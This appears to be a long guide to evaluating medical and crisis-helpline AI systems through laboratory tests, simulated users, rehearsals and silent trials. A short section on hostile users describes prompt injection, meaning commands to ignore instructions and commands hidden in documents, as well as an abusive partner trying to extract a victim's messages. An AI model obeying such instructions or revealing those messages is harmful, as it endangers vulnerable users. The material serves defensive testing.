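At least some of the cases held out from development should come from a site that contributed nothing to it and has different equipment, record-keeping and users. Images from a second hospital might have exposed the kidney model's fault before the silent trial. The charity could test its system on conversations from another helpline, with permission and with identifying details removed.

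Wu and colleagues published 30% of their test cases and kept the rest private. They gave one model the published answers to consult and trained another on them to see what cheating would look like. Both models scored almost perfectly on the published cases but not on the private ones. None of the systems in the main study showed that pattern, which is good evidence that they had not memorised the answers. All the cases came from Stanford, so the results don't show how the systems would perform at other hospitals.

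Next, the team takes a case with a known answer, damages one part of the input, and checks whether the system still does the right thing.

| Input | Damage to add | Acceptable behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Typed messages | Misspellings, dialect, two languages in one message, a sentence sent in fragments | The same alert as for the clean version |
| Speech | Traffic noise, an unfamiliar accent, a lost second of sound | The same response, or a request to repeat |
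| Images | Blur, poor light, a different camera | The same finding while a specialist could still read the image; after that, a rejection with a reason |
| Patient records | Missing fields, wrong units, an implausible value | A request for the missing fact, or no recommendation |

It helps to degrade the inputs gradually until performance falls, then compare that point with conditions in the field. A laboratory test under the Thai clinics' usual lighting, for example, could have estimated how many photographs the system would reject.

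A language model can suggest changes to text, but people need to check them. In NOHARM, a model proposed 20 changes to each case, such as an extra illness in the patient's history, and specialists picked 10 that did not change the correct advice. Every system scored lower on the altered versions. Dialect is harder to generate because swapping a few words by rule produces a caricature. Native speakers should write those messages. *Ensuring Safety and Trust*, an earlier paper on MedGuard, treats colloquial wording, errors, Chinese and Spanish as separate tests, and a system may well pass one and fail another.

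NOHARM has 100 cases with 11 versions of each, including the altered ones, for a total of 1,100 tasks. Results on versions of the same case correlated at between 0.5 and 0.85, so by the survey formula given earlier, the 1,100 tasks give only as much information as about 116 to 183 independent ones.

### Reporting each subgroup

MedGuard asked models to predict the risk of death or the cost of care in cases written to differ only in the patient's sex, race or ethnicity. A model passed if its prediction stayed the same. The average score for race was 0.11, and no model scored above 0.5.

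A team that copies this test should first run the unchanged case several times to measure how much the model's output varies. Otherwise, the team could mistake that variation for an effect of race.

Swapping one word in a case can't reveal every inequality, because some failures come from inputs that differ between groups. For example, a skin-cancer model may fail on dark skin, or an assistant may misread how older people describe despair. The team therefore needs real or realistic cases from every subgroup it intends to serve, and a separate result for each. Where a subgroup has too few cases to support a conclusion, the team should say so and report the number of cases.

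### Rare dangerous cases and the NOHARM study

Rare dangers need their own test set. Incident reports and near misses are the obvious sources, and experienced staff can add cases they worry about. The team must also decide before testing what a good response to each case would contain, and NOHARM is a useful model for doing this.

Wu and colleagues started with 4,356 written questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. They chose 100 cases across ten specialties and altered details so that nobody could identify the patients. They then listed 4,249 things a doctor might plausibly do in these cases, such as ordering a scan or stopping a drug. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each action from 1 to 9 according to whether its benefits outweighed its harms. These ratings defined two kinds of error. An error of omission leaves out an action that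 the patient needed, and an error of commission recommends an inappropriate one. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it that way.

One patient had advanced melanoma and had reacted dangerously to an infusion of an immunotherapy drug, but wanted to continue treatment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose and referring the patient urgently to an allergy specialist. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion, with protective drugs given beforehand.

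The main comparison covered 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. The advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The clinical tools had the lowest rates, and the differences among the four were not statistically significant. Giving no advice could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases.

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which reviewers easily overlook when they read an answer looking for mistakes. Reviewers therefore need a list of necessary actions, written before they see the answer. A developer can also have its own system tested on NOHARM's cases through MAST, a suite of medical tests that connects to the system and runs the cases automatically.

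The percentages are scores against a checklist, and Wu and colleagues warn against treating them as rates of harm in practice. The software that graded the answers often counted advice as missing if it was only implied, and many omissions concerned counselling or follow-up that a doctor might have arranged anyway. The cases were mostly non-urgent outpatient problems, each with one question and one answer. A hundred cases is also a small sample for a safety claim, as the charity's calculation showed. The scores don't measure what doctors would do with the advice. In a separate experiment with 101 physicians, many left out good recommendations that the AI had given them, which is a problem to examine in rehearsal.

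### Referring and declining

*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users to help. *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* (Voss, 2026) describes what appears to be the same research, by the company Scale AI. Despite the title, the 35% refers to test conversations, not chatbots. Failures were most pronounced in longer conversations, where the models tended to offer sympathy instead of a referral.

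The charity should therefore score recognition and action separately. To score action, it should check whether the assistant raised an alert in the test copy of the counsellors' queue. If the assistant writes that a counsellor will join shortly but never raises the alert, it has failed, even though a grader who reads only the transcript might pass it.

Each test conversation that calls for a counsellor should be paired with a nearly identical one that doesn't. "I can't do this any more" might refer to a person's life or to a job. Such pairs expose an assistant that reacts to a phrase without understanding the situation. The same method works for requests that the assistant should decline, such as a question about how much medication to take. Declining too readily is also unsafe, as the 37% figure for giving no advice shows.

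### Hostile and confused users

Hostile testers try to make the system misbehave. They pretend to be staff, tell it to ignore its instructions, or hide commands in a document it will read. For the charity, the most dangerous hostile user may be a violent partner who picks up the victim's phone and asks what the last messages were about. The team should test whether the assistant reveals them.

Confused users cause problems unintentionally when they contradict themselves, answer a question nobody asked, or think they are writing to a person. Some confidently state false information, and MedGuard tests whether a model will correct it. MedGuard also tested adding instructions to behave safely, but the improvements were limited and inconsistent. Developers should therefore rerun the tests after adding such an instruction rather than assume it has fixed the fault.

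Many of these problems appear only after several messages, so a complete programme includes long conversations, which take human testers a long time. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* notes that human testers are expensive and that fixed lists of prompts lose their value once developers have trained models on them. A common solution is to have a language model play the user.

### Building simulated users

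The team starts with a profile that describes who the simulated user is, what they want, how they write, how much danger they are in and when they will reveal that danger. A language model receives the profile as its instructions and exchanges messages with the system under test, up to a set limit. A second model, the judge, then scores the conversation against written criteria.

Bentley, Alexander and colleagues (2025) used this design in VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots handle suicide risk. Clinicians and academic experts developed the scoring criteria. Each simulated user has a preset level of risk, so the team can check whether the chatbot responded appropriately. For example, if the profile describes someone with a plan to end their life, the chatbot should respond to that danger.

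Simulated users make it easy to test many combinations of person and problem, and to repeat the tests after every fix. They also allow tests that would be unethical with real people in distress. But a simulated user's profile contains only what its writers thought of, and simulated users cannot show how a reply would affect a real person.

### The study of 810 conversations

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used simulated users to test nine chatbots. Each user profile paired one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) with one of six intentions, such as seeking approval for a risky act or playing down symptoms. Each of the 30 profiles had three conversations with each chatbot, 810 in total, and each conversation had up to ten exchanges. The simulated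 users were told to draw out unsafe replies, but could not directly ask for step-by-step instructions for self-harm, violence or crime. A judge model scored the replies from 1 to 10 on 13 measures related to mental health.

The chatbot's replies grew more worrying as conversations went on, most quickly when the simulated user had mania or psychosis. Often the chatbot gave support that would suit most people but was wrong for that user. *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, an earlier version of the paper, gives the example of someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder who asks for reassurance about contamination. The reassurance brings relief, so the person asks again, and the compulsion continues.

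With eight of the chatbots, at least 482 of the 720 conversations included a reply that scored 7 or more for concerning behaviour. When the researchers replaced the first such reply with a safer one, later replies improved by only about 0.4 points over the next five exchanges.

The ninth chatbot, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, did far better, with the lowest average score, 1.02. However, the same model also played the users and scored the individual replies, and the researchers found that judge models were lenient towards their own output. With OpenAI's GPT-5 as both user and judge, Claude's average rose to 1.9. That was still below the 3.02 of the next-best chatbot in the original test, although the researchers did not report rerunning the other eight in the same way. It would be better for a team to use a judge from a different supplier than the system it is testing.

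Human checks on the judge were only moderately reassuring, because the doctors who rated the exchanges did not agree with each other very much. Twenty-seven doctors rated a sample, and their scores had a correlation of 0.49 with the judge's, compared with 0.41 between two doctors rating the same exchange. The judge's scores therefore matched the doctors' scores at least as well as those matched each other.

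The study is most useful for deciding what to monitor in a trial. It suggests which users need the closest attention, and that supervisors should keep watching after a safe start. It cannot be used to estimate how often problems will occur, as the University of Oxford notes in its summary, because the simulated users were trying to provoke failures. The researchers also tested the underlying models without the filters, memory and special instructions that a finished product may have. Each profile had only three conversations with each chatbot, so even if a pairing showed no faults, its true fault rate could be as high as 63% at 95% confidence.

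### Checking simulated users against real transcripts

The doctors also rated the realism of the simulated messages, judging 80% broadly plausible or genuine and 1% clearly artificial. Clinicians gave VERA-MH's simulated users mixed ratings, both for realism and for how well the conversations conveyed the intended risk. Even plausible messages may differ from those a particular service receives.

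The charity can check this against its own past conversations, once it has permission to use them and has removed identifying details.

- Compare what can be counted: the length of messages, the number of misspellings, how long people take to mention danger, and how many leave halfway through.
- Show counsellors pairs of conversations, one real and one simulated, and ask which is real. If they are right about half the time, they are guessing. If they are right 80% of the time, ask what gave the simulation away and rewrite the profile.
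- Ask counsellors who have not seen the profile to estimate the person's risk. If they can't find the danger that the profile describes, the simulated user may be at fault when the assistant misses it.
- Give the assistant a real conversation up to a certain message and score its next reply. Then compare its failures with those it makes with simulated users.

The last check is the most important, because a slightly unrealistic simulated user is still useful if it exposes the same faults as real people do. The check works for only one reply at a time, since the real person was answering a volunteer and their next message may make no sense after a different reply from the assistant.

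### Test writers with lived experience

People who have been through a crisis can tell the team things that are missing from transcripts, such as what they typed and then deleted. They can contribute without using the assistant. A contributor drafts the opening messages and explains how the simulated user would react to a kind reply, a cold one or a list of phone numbers. Staff turn this into a profile and run the conversation. The contributor then reads the transcript, marks anything a real person wouldn't say, and grades the assistant's replies.

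Evaluators should report grades from people who have used a crisis line alongside those from counsellors, who can judge whether the alert came in time but not whether the person would have kept writing. Averaging the two sets of grades would hide cases in which the assistant did everything correctly and still drove the person away.

Reading a bad reply to a suicidal person can be distressing, especially for someone who was once in that position. Staff should therefore read the transcripts first and remove the worst. Nobody needs a survivor to confirm that encouraging suicide is dangerous. The remaining precautions are mostly common sense:

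- Invite people who are not currently in crisis, and let them rule out any subject without giving a reason.
- Describe the content of each transcript before they open it.
- Keep sessions short, and pay in full even if someone stops early.
- Name a support worker from outside the project, and call each person the next day if they agree to it.
- Never require anyone to use their own story. If they choose to, change the details before the developers see it, as Wu and colleagues did with their patients.

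Someone who lives with a violent partner should not receive any of this material at home or on a shared device. Working at the charity's office may be their only safe option.

### Robots and vehicles

Testing in software alone leaves out the physical machine, so engineers usually add the real parts step by step. In software-in-the-loop testing, the finished control software runs with a simulated machine and surroundings, receiving artificial sensor readings and sending its commands to the simulation. The team can run thousands of dangerous situations, repeat any of them exactly, and find errors in the code that will control the real machine.

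Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects real equipment, such as the onboard computer, a sensor or a motor, to a simulation that runs in real time. This exposes delays, lost messages, faulty drivers and poor reactions to a broken part. Singh and colleagues describe a hypothetical robot arm that passes a large set of simulated tests but then makes unsafe contact with a real object because the simulation assumed an ideal gripper and perfectly regular timing.

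They also outline a safer way to find such a fault. The robot's real controller and gripper handle a contained load in a guarded area, while the rest of the warehouse is simulated. Testers introduce delays, instruments record force and timing, and a relay stops the machine if the force exceeds a limit. This setup does not test contact with people, because nobody is in the area.

Singh and colleagues also judge evidence by its weakest part, so a million successful grasps in simulation can't make up for an unmeasured delay on the real controller.

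A robot's equivalent of declining is to stop, but *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that stopping can be unsafe when the robot is balancing or carrying a load. Testers should therefore disconnect a sensor mid-step or mid-lift, as well as when the robot is standing still, and check that it reaches a safe position each time.

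## Rehearsals with actors and volunteers

A laboratory test usually gives the system a complete written case. In real use, a person has to decide what to mention, put it into words, understand the reply and act on it. In a rehearsal, people who are not in danger do all this with an invented problem. A system that has passed its laboratory tests should go through rehearsals before field trials with affected users, because much of its accuracy can be lost in conversation.

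### What the public got from chatbots that knew the answers

The clearest evidence comes from a randomised study by Andrew Bean, Adam Mahdi and colleagues at Oxford, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes the design. Nearly 1,300 online participants each received a medical scenario written by doctors and had to work out what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some used a chatbot, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine.

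The scenarios contained distractions as well as symptoms. VentureBeat's *Just add humans* describes one in which a student gets a crippling headache on a night out. It hurts him to look down, which is an important symptom. The scenario also mentions the stressful exams he has just finished, as a distraction. He has bleeding around the brain and needs to go to hospital at once.

The three models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. Given the full text of the scenarios, they identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the models did so in at most 34.5% of cases, and the control group did so in 47.0%. The models alone chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time, compared with about 44% for people using them.

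Both the models and the volunteers left out important information. GPT-4o suggested a relevant condition in only 65.7% of its conversations. One volunteer with a gallstones scenario described severe stomach pains after a takeaway but didn't say where the pain was or how often it came. Command R+ suggested indigestion, and the volunteer agreed.

The second breakdown came after the model had given the right answer. GPT-4o's conversations contained a relevant condition about twice as often as the volunteers' final answers did. *Bot-ched advice* (Blackburn, 2025) reports that people had often stopped considering the right diagnosis by the end of the chat. The models tended to mix good suggestions with poor ones, and the volunteers couldn't tell which were which.

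The volunteers' wording also affected the advice they received. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* compares two volunteers who described the brain bleed to GPT-4o. Both mentioned a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and the model told them to get help immediately. The other had a "terrible headache", and the model suggested it was a migraine and recommended rest in a dark room, which could have killed a real patient. A triage nurse would have asked the second volunteer how quickly the headache came on.

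### Whether simulated users would have predicted this

Bean and colleagues also had language models play the patients. These simulated users identified a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, according to VentureBeat. The control group did so 47.0% of the time, and real people using chatbots did worse than that. A developer who tested only with simulated users would have wrongly concluded that chatbots improved on the control group's result.

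Later work with other models found similar results. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same non-medical tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start and objected less when something went wrong. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) also reports that simulated users write more readable messages and give chatbots much more positive feedback than real users do.

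The chatbots in the Oxford study date from late 2024, and current models may well do better. But more medical knowledge would not have helped much, since the models already had nearly all the diagnoses right. The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* reports that Bean and colleagues expect a medical chatbot for the public would have to ask for information itself, which some newer systems do. Nobody seems to have repeated the trial with current models and human volunteers, so the size of the gap today is unknown. A team with a new model should measure the gap rather than assume it has closed.

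### Choosing the stand-ins

Trained actors can play the same person the same way many times and hold back a fact until the system asks for it. This makes them the best choice for comparing two versions of a system. Untrained volunteers are less consistent, but they show whether ordinary people would think to mention the fact.

The charity's counsellors can also play the user. They have read thousands of real messages and can improvise convincingly, but they know what a counsellor needs to hear and will probably say it too early.

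Counsellors are also needed in their own role, because the charity's hazard list includes a counsellor who overlooks an alert. The team should mix real and false alerts in the proportion it expects in service. If the assistant wrongly flags 5% of ordinary conversations on the charity's line, counsellors will see about 19 alerts a day, of which 13 or 14 are false. That is about three alerts in a four-hour rehearsal. Packing 30 into the same session would save time, but it would also keep counsellors watching for the next one, which could hide the lapses in attention the rehearsal is meant to detect. The team could use crowded sessions to find confusing screens and a few full-length shifts to measure missed alerts.

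### Writing scenarios and briefing participants

A scenario needs a description of the person, the facts they know, the order in which they would reveal them, and an outcome that only the scorers see. In one possible scenario for the charity, a woman writes that she is behind on her rent. Her partner controls her bank account and has threatened her, but she mentions him only if the assistant asks why she can't pay. If the assistant sends a list of phone numbers without asking anything, she stops replying. The assistant should alert a counsellor once she describes the threats, and should never suggest that she confront her partner.

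The woman's stated problem is not her most urgent one, which is common on a helpline and easy to leave out of a test. Scenarios should also include people who need no urgent help. Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, included patients whose complaint had already resolved, to see whether the system would diagnose an illness they did not have. They piloted 20 scenarios and then used 100 different ones in the main study.

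Volunteers tend to copy the wording on the card they are given. A drawing that shows where the pain is, or a short recording of an argument, makes them use their own words. Nagda and colleagues separated signs that an actor can imitate, such as a change in movement, from physical abnormalities that no actor can produce. These abnormalities have to be tested with recordings of real patients or at a later stage.

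The briefing should explain how to use the system and include a practice session, but it shouldn't reveal the hazard under test, because participants would then look for it. It should also tell them that the team is testing the system, not them. On a helpline project, some "healthy" volunteers will have been in a crisis themselves, so the charity should take the same precautions as with its test writers. The charity should also agree with participants on a phrase that means "I am no longer acting", since an observer can't reliably tell acted distress from real distress.

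The rarer the fault the team wants to find, the more participants it needs. By the same calculation as for the laboratory test, 29 sessions give a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one user in ten, but the same chance of seeing a fault that affects one in a hundred requires 299 sessions. Rehearsals are therefore good for finding common misunderstandings, while the team still needs laboratory tests to find rare failures.

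### Scoring sessions and using the failures

The most useful measure is what the participant says they would do next. The team should ask about this before asking whether the participant liked the system, because people can enjoy a conversation that leads them to a bad decision. Independent raters then compare the transcript with the scenario's expected outcome, without knowing which version of the system produced it.

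Before they start rating, raters need practice on the same few transcripts. In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), two raters judged how chatbots communicated in a selection of the Oxford conversations. When a model failed to respond, one rater attributed it to a technical fault and the other called it hostile. Either reading is defensible, but the team has to choose one before it tallies the ratings.

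Each failure should then go back to the laboratory in a form that suits its cause.

| What went wrong | Likely repair | New laboratory test |
|---|---|---|
| The person left out a vital fact and the assistant didn't ask | Make the assistant ask | The same opening message, with the fact missing |
| The person gave the fact and the assistant misread it | Correct the model or its instructions | The exact message, with several rewordings |
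| The assistant buried good advice among poor advice | Give fewer suggestions, the urgent one first | A check that the urgent step comes first |
| The person understood the advice and ignored it | Change the wording, or bring in a counsellor sooner | None: this needs another rehearsal |

The next rehearsal needs new participants, because people who have used the assistant once have learned what information to give it. A team that is short of volunteers should save some to test the version it expects to release.

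### AMIE's simulated consultations

Google tested AMIE, its experimental system for medical conversations, with actors before trying it with patients in a clinic. The studies with actors followed the format of an exam in which medical students interview a trained actor and examiners grade the students. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024) describes the first of these studies.

Twenty actors in Canada and India played 149 patients, most with heart, lung, digestive or neurological complaints. Each simulated patient had two text conversations of up to 20 minutes, one with AMIE and one with a primary care doctor, in random order and without being told which was which. Afterwards the actors rated each conversation, and AMIE and the doctor each listed the likely diagnoses. Specialists then judged both. AMIE's lists were more accurate than the doctors', and the actors rated AMIE higher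 on 24 of 26 measures.

The doctors were at a disadvantage because few of them normally diagnose patients by typing. AMIE's replies were also longer and had a recognisable style, so the actors and specialists may have guessed which conversations were with AMIE.

Later rehearsals removed some of the simplifications. For *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), actors sent skin photos and test results during the chat, and the researchers used a phone to photograph some of these on a screen to imitate the poor images patients send. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), AMIE collected the patient's history and left the medical advice to a supervising doctor. The comparison groups of doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants worked under the same restrictions.

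AMIE's success with actors is consistent with the Oxford result because the two studies measured different things. Google tested whether AMIE reached the right diagnosis, while Bean and colleagues tested whether the volunteers did. AMIE also led the interview, whereas the Oxford volunteers had to decide for themselves what to say.

The choice of actors probably helped AMIE as well. They were medical students, junior doctors and nurse practitioners with experience of such examinations. The researchers acknowledge that the actors may have described their symptoms with more structure and detail than patients would. The Oxford volunteers often didn't know, as someone with medical training would, that the timing of a headache matters.

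Patients in the clinic brought things the actors had not, including real anxiety and a wide range of health and computer literacy. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) also had to exclude two patients during their chats because the patients wanted to discuss something other than the complaint on record. One had a concern related to pregnancy and the other a concern about mental health, both of which were outside the trial. The trial excluded mental health because the rehearsals had not covered it. That was the right decision, and the charity should likewise not launch the assistant in any language nobody has rehearsed in.

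### A care robot for older people

A robot's surroundings are part of the test. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) calls aged care homes extreme environments for robots. Walkers and hoists stand in corridors, furniture gets moved, the light changes during the day, and noise interferes with speech recognition. The paper also cites field studies in which such details led people to use robots differently than laboratory work had suggested.

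Suppose a robot checks a bedroom at night and calls staff if the resident has fallen. The first sessions take place in a mock bedroom with healthy volunteers. The team starts with a tidy, quiet room and adds one difficulty at a time: a walker beside the bed, a loud television, a volunteer lying half hidden behind an armchair. The team then combines these difficulties, because a robot that can find a hidden person by voice may fail when the television is on. The volunteers should also kneel to look for a slipper or sit on the floor, since these ordinary movements are likely to cause false alarms.

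Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend measuring false alarms per day, time to recover from faults, staff workload and long-term reliability. The team should define the first three in the laboratory and keep the same definitions in the pilot, or it won't be able to tell whether the robot has got worse or is just being measured differently. To measure recovery time, the team should have a care worker restart the robot from the written instructions with no engineers in the room. A good result would apply to a care home with staff on duty, but in a private home the robot might stand idle until a relative visits.

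Laboratory sessions are too short to show that false alarms are rare. The rule of three applies to time as well as to cases, so if the robot raises no false alarms in eight hours, the 95% upper bound is 3/8 of an alarm per hour, or nine a day. Two weeks in each of two bedrooms would give 28 days of use, and if there were no false alarms in that time, the bound would fall to about one every nine days. The results would still reflect the habits of only two people.

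That is a reason for a very small pilot, but the team should still go through the stages in between. The team can first test the robot in a spare room of the care home, with a member of staff as the sleeper, and then run the fall detector in residents' rooms with its alarms hidden, provided it has approval and the residents' consent. A moving robot can trip someone even if its alarms are hidden, so the first nights with one are a live trial, even with one resident, and need a member of staff close enough to stop it. Staff should also keep up their usual checks, so that nobody depends on the robot to notice a fall.

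### How stand-ins differ from affected users

Stand-ins are often the people who are easiest to recruit. In *A Dataset of Robot-Patient and Doctor-Patient Medical Dialogues* (2026), 325 volunteers played patients with conditions such as heart failure and Lewy body dementia, which affects memory and attention. Most were students, 87% were aged 18 to 24, and all spoke fluent English. They could refer to a printed summary of their symptoms as they spoke. That was sensible for collecting speech recordings, but a student with a written summary won't lose track of the conversation as someone with dementia might.

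Recruiting older volunteers and people who are less fluent or rarely use computers would solve part of this problem. Interruptions, a small phone and a time limit can make a session less comfortable. None of these changes recreates the fear of someone whose partner may be in the next room.

Trust is even harder to test with actors, because their secrets are invented and they lose nothing if those secrets leak. Doctors who reviewed the clinic conversations rated AMIE more highly than reviewers had in the earlier simulations, when it ran on an older model. But Brodeur and colleagues report that patients rated AMIE lower than the actors had, and that fewer than half of the patients felt it would keep their information confidential. The actors in the first study also didn't know when they were talking to an AI, which made the comparison with doctors fairer but didn't show how people respond when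 they know. The charity should tell at least some of its volunteers that the assistant is an AI and see whether they hold more back.

Stand-ins can also make a system look worse than it is. A volunteer who feels no pain may accept the first plausible answer when a real patient would keep asking, so it is risky to treat the Oxford study's 34.5% as the success rate of sick people using chatbots. The comparison with the control group is more reliable because its members were also role-playing and had just as little at stake. A lack of motivation therefore can't by itself explain why the people with chatbots did worse.

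## Silent trials on live data

In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, the team runs the system on real cases as they arrive, rather than on the invented cases used in rehearsals. The team hides the system's output from everyone who makes decisions about those cases.

### How a silent trial works

The team runs the frozen version on the computers and live data it would use in service. For each case, the system stores its output, the time and the inputs available then. Staff work as usual and cannot open these records. A separate research team later compares the stored outputs with what happened. In the kidney study, for example, researchers ran the model on ultrasound images from each clinic visit and later looked up which children had surgery.

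Much of the work in a silent trial is in the software around the model. *STEP* (Campanella, Croken and colleagues, 2026) describes a reusable program for silent trials in pathology. Three institutions have used it to test a model that predicts a cancer mutation from an ordinary stained slide. The program looks for eligible cases at set intervals, sends each slide to the model once, records failed runs and attaches laboratory results that arrive later. Its log lets a team count the eligible cases the model never received, the runs that failed and the results that came too late to use. An accuracy figure leaves these out because it covers only the cases that produced an answer.

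A progression criterion should also count examinations done during an outage as failures, since a doctor waiting for a result would not have one. *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* describes software that ran alongside normal care until overloaded hardware stopped it for 14 days. The researchers left the 3,610 examinations from those days out of their turnaround times, which is reasonable for measuring normal speed but not for deciding whether the software should progress.

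The team also has to decide what counts as the right answer. The rib researchers used radiologists' reports. They then checked CT scans for 11 cases in which the software had flagged a fracture that the report did not mention. The scans confirmed seven of the fractures, so some of the software's apparent false alarms were fractures the radiologists had missed. The researchers picked those 11 cases, so the result does not show how often this happens.

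Finding misses among the unflagged cases takes a lot of reading, and a small random sample is not enough. Suppose the charity runs its assistant silently on 15,000 conversations and it flags 1,000. Counsellors read all of those, plus a random 600 of the other 14,000, and find no crises in the random sample. By the rule of three, up to 0.5% of the unflagged conversations could still be crises. That is up to 70 missed crises, when the full set should contain only about 300. Counsellors can find more of the misses by also reading every conversation that a volunteer escalated. If volunteers recognise most crises, this will find most of the assistant's misses, and the random sample is needed only to check for crises that both the volunteers and the assistant missed.

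### Faults that stored data hides

Stored records are often more complete than live ones because staff fill in forms late. In *Development of a machine learning model to predict intensive care unit bed demand*, Hunter, Vaidya and colleagues (2026) built two models to forecast how many intensive care beds three London hospital sites would need after planned surgery. One used basic clinical data, and the other also used booking and assessment forms. At every site, the model with the forms did as well as or better than the basic one on stored records, but worse during three weeks of silent running. The forms were 85–95% complete in the stored records but only 45–55% complete when the model made its forecasts.

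The silent run also reversed a second comparison. On stored records, the hospitals' existing booking system forecast demand better than either model at all three sites, but on live data the simpler model beat it at two of them. A team that relied on stored records alone would have dropped a useful model. The size of the advantage is uncertain because there were only 81 intensive care admissions during the three weeks.

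*DEPLOYR* (2023), a paper on running models inside hospital record systems, points out that developers sometimes make a related mistake by excluding patients based on facts that emerge only later. For instance, they might test a model for detecting an infection only on patients who eventually received a clear diagnosis, but in practice it would also be used on patients whose diagnosis stayed unclear.

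The mix of cases can change too. *From prediction to practice* describes a 13-month silent test of a model that predicts which patients will miss an MRI appointment. The model's AUC (also written AUROC), which measures how well it ranks cases, fell from 0.65 to 0.61. Prostate scans had grown from 2–3% of appointments to 5%. Staff also filled in the reason for the appointment more often, and the model relied on that field more than on any other.

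Silent running is also the first chance to measure how often real cases trigger alerts, and when. The charity's expected 19 alerts a day might be easy to handle if spread out, but not if most arrived between ten and midnight.

Some models perform about as well in silent trials as in earlier tests. At Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London, a model that predicts whether a patient's stay will be short or long ran silently for six months. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports results consistent with the earlier test, with an average accuracy of 78%.

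### The kidney study in detail

Many infants with a swollen kidney get better without treatment, while others need surgery. Doctors monitor these infants with repeated ultrasounds, sometimes for years, and may order a more invasive test with a radioactive tracer, a needle and a catheter. The developers wanted their model to predict from an ultrasound which children would need surgery, so that others could avoid the invasive test. They considered a missed obstruction especially harmful, so they set the model's threshold to target 90% sensitivity.

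*The silent trial* reports each step of what followed. Specificity here is the share of unobstructed kidneys that the model correctly cleared.

| Training data | Test data | Change | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Held-out part of the original | None | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| Original | First silent trial | None | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Original | First silent trial | Age and side added | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
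| Original | First silent trial | Age and side added, image processing matched | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Original and first silent trial | Second silent trial | Age and side added, image processing matched | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |
| Original and first silent trial | Second silent trial | Image processing matched, no age or side | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

In the first silent trial, the model flagged all 523 kidneys as obstructed, although 387 were not. The model was meant to spare children an invasive test, but if doctors had followed it, they would have had a reason to order the test for every child.

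The researchers first suspected that a change in the patients was responsible. The new children were younger, averaging 35 weeks compared with 61 before, and right kidneys made up 42% of the obstructed ones, up from 36%. Both differences were real, but giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney as inputs barely helped.

The main fault was in the image file format. The original images were processed JPEGs, and the new ones were PNGs. Applying the same processing to the new images did not fix the problem, but saving them as JPEGs and reloading them did. JPEG compression slightly alters an image, usually in ways that people don't notice, and the model had evidently come to depend on these changes. The original test could not have revealed this, because its images came from the same set as the training images.

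The 0.85 comes from the same 523 kidneys that exposed the fault, so the second silent trial, with 711 kidneys, is better evidence. The retrained model ranked those kidneys well but still flagged 46% of the unobstructed ones. It raised about 290 false alarms and 73 correct alarms, so only one flagged kidney in five was obstructed. AUROC does not reflect this because it does not depend on the threshold the developers chose.

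The subgroup results are weaker than the paper claims. It incorrectly states that specificity was above 50% in all cases, and it concludes that every group would benefit. Its table shows 48% for children with swelling on the left and exactly 50% for two postal areas. The margin of error for the 48% extends to 53%, so left-sided cases may not really differ from the rest.

The text also reports sensitivity above 90% in every subgroup, although one postal area had no obstructed kidneys from which to calculate it, and other subgroups had very few. The 100% sensitivity for girls is based on six obstructed kidneys and is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 39%. The 100% for children with swelling on both sides is based on one obstructed kidney.

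Even the main totals are less reliable than they appear. The first trial reported 523 kidneys from 150 children, who would normally have 300, because the researchers counted each scan of a kidney separately. They treated these scans as independent, which makes the margins of error too narrow. They also defined obstruction by whether the child had surgery, a decision that varies with the surgeon and the family.

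### What silent trials measure and neglect

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (*Nature Health*, 2026) is the fullest survey of the method. Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues screened 891 records from 2015 to 2025 and found 75 silent trials, far fewer than the roughly 1,800 registered studies that Rokach placed at the silent stage. Rokach's looser sorting probably explains part of the gap, and many registered trials may be unfinished or unpublished.

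Nearly all of the 75 studies reported technical measures such as AUC. Far fewer checked the outputs against what was wrong with the patients, and those that did varied greatly in thoroughness. The studies also paid relatively little attention to how people would interact with the system, or to involving patients and staff. Tikhomirov told Adelaide University that some trials used measures with no clinical value.

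The kidney study was better than most at involving people. Its researchers surveyed 44 patients and families, of whom 68% supported the use of AI in their care. The rest worried that it would replace contact with the doctor, or felt they knew too little about it. The team used these answers to plan what to explain to families. A silent trial leaves plenty of time for such work, since staff and patients are already on site and have no output to react to.

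### Whether silent trials should be mandatory

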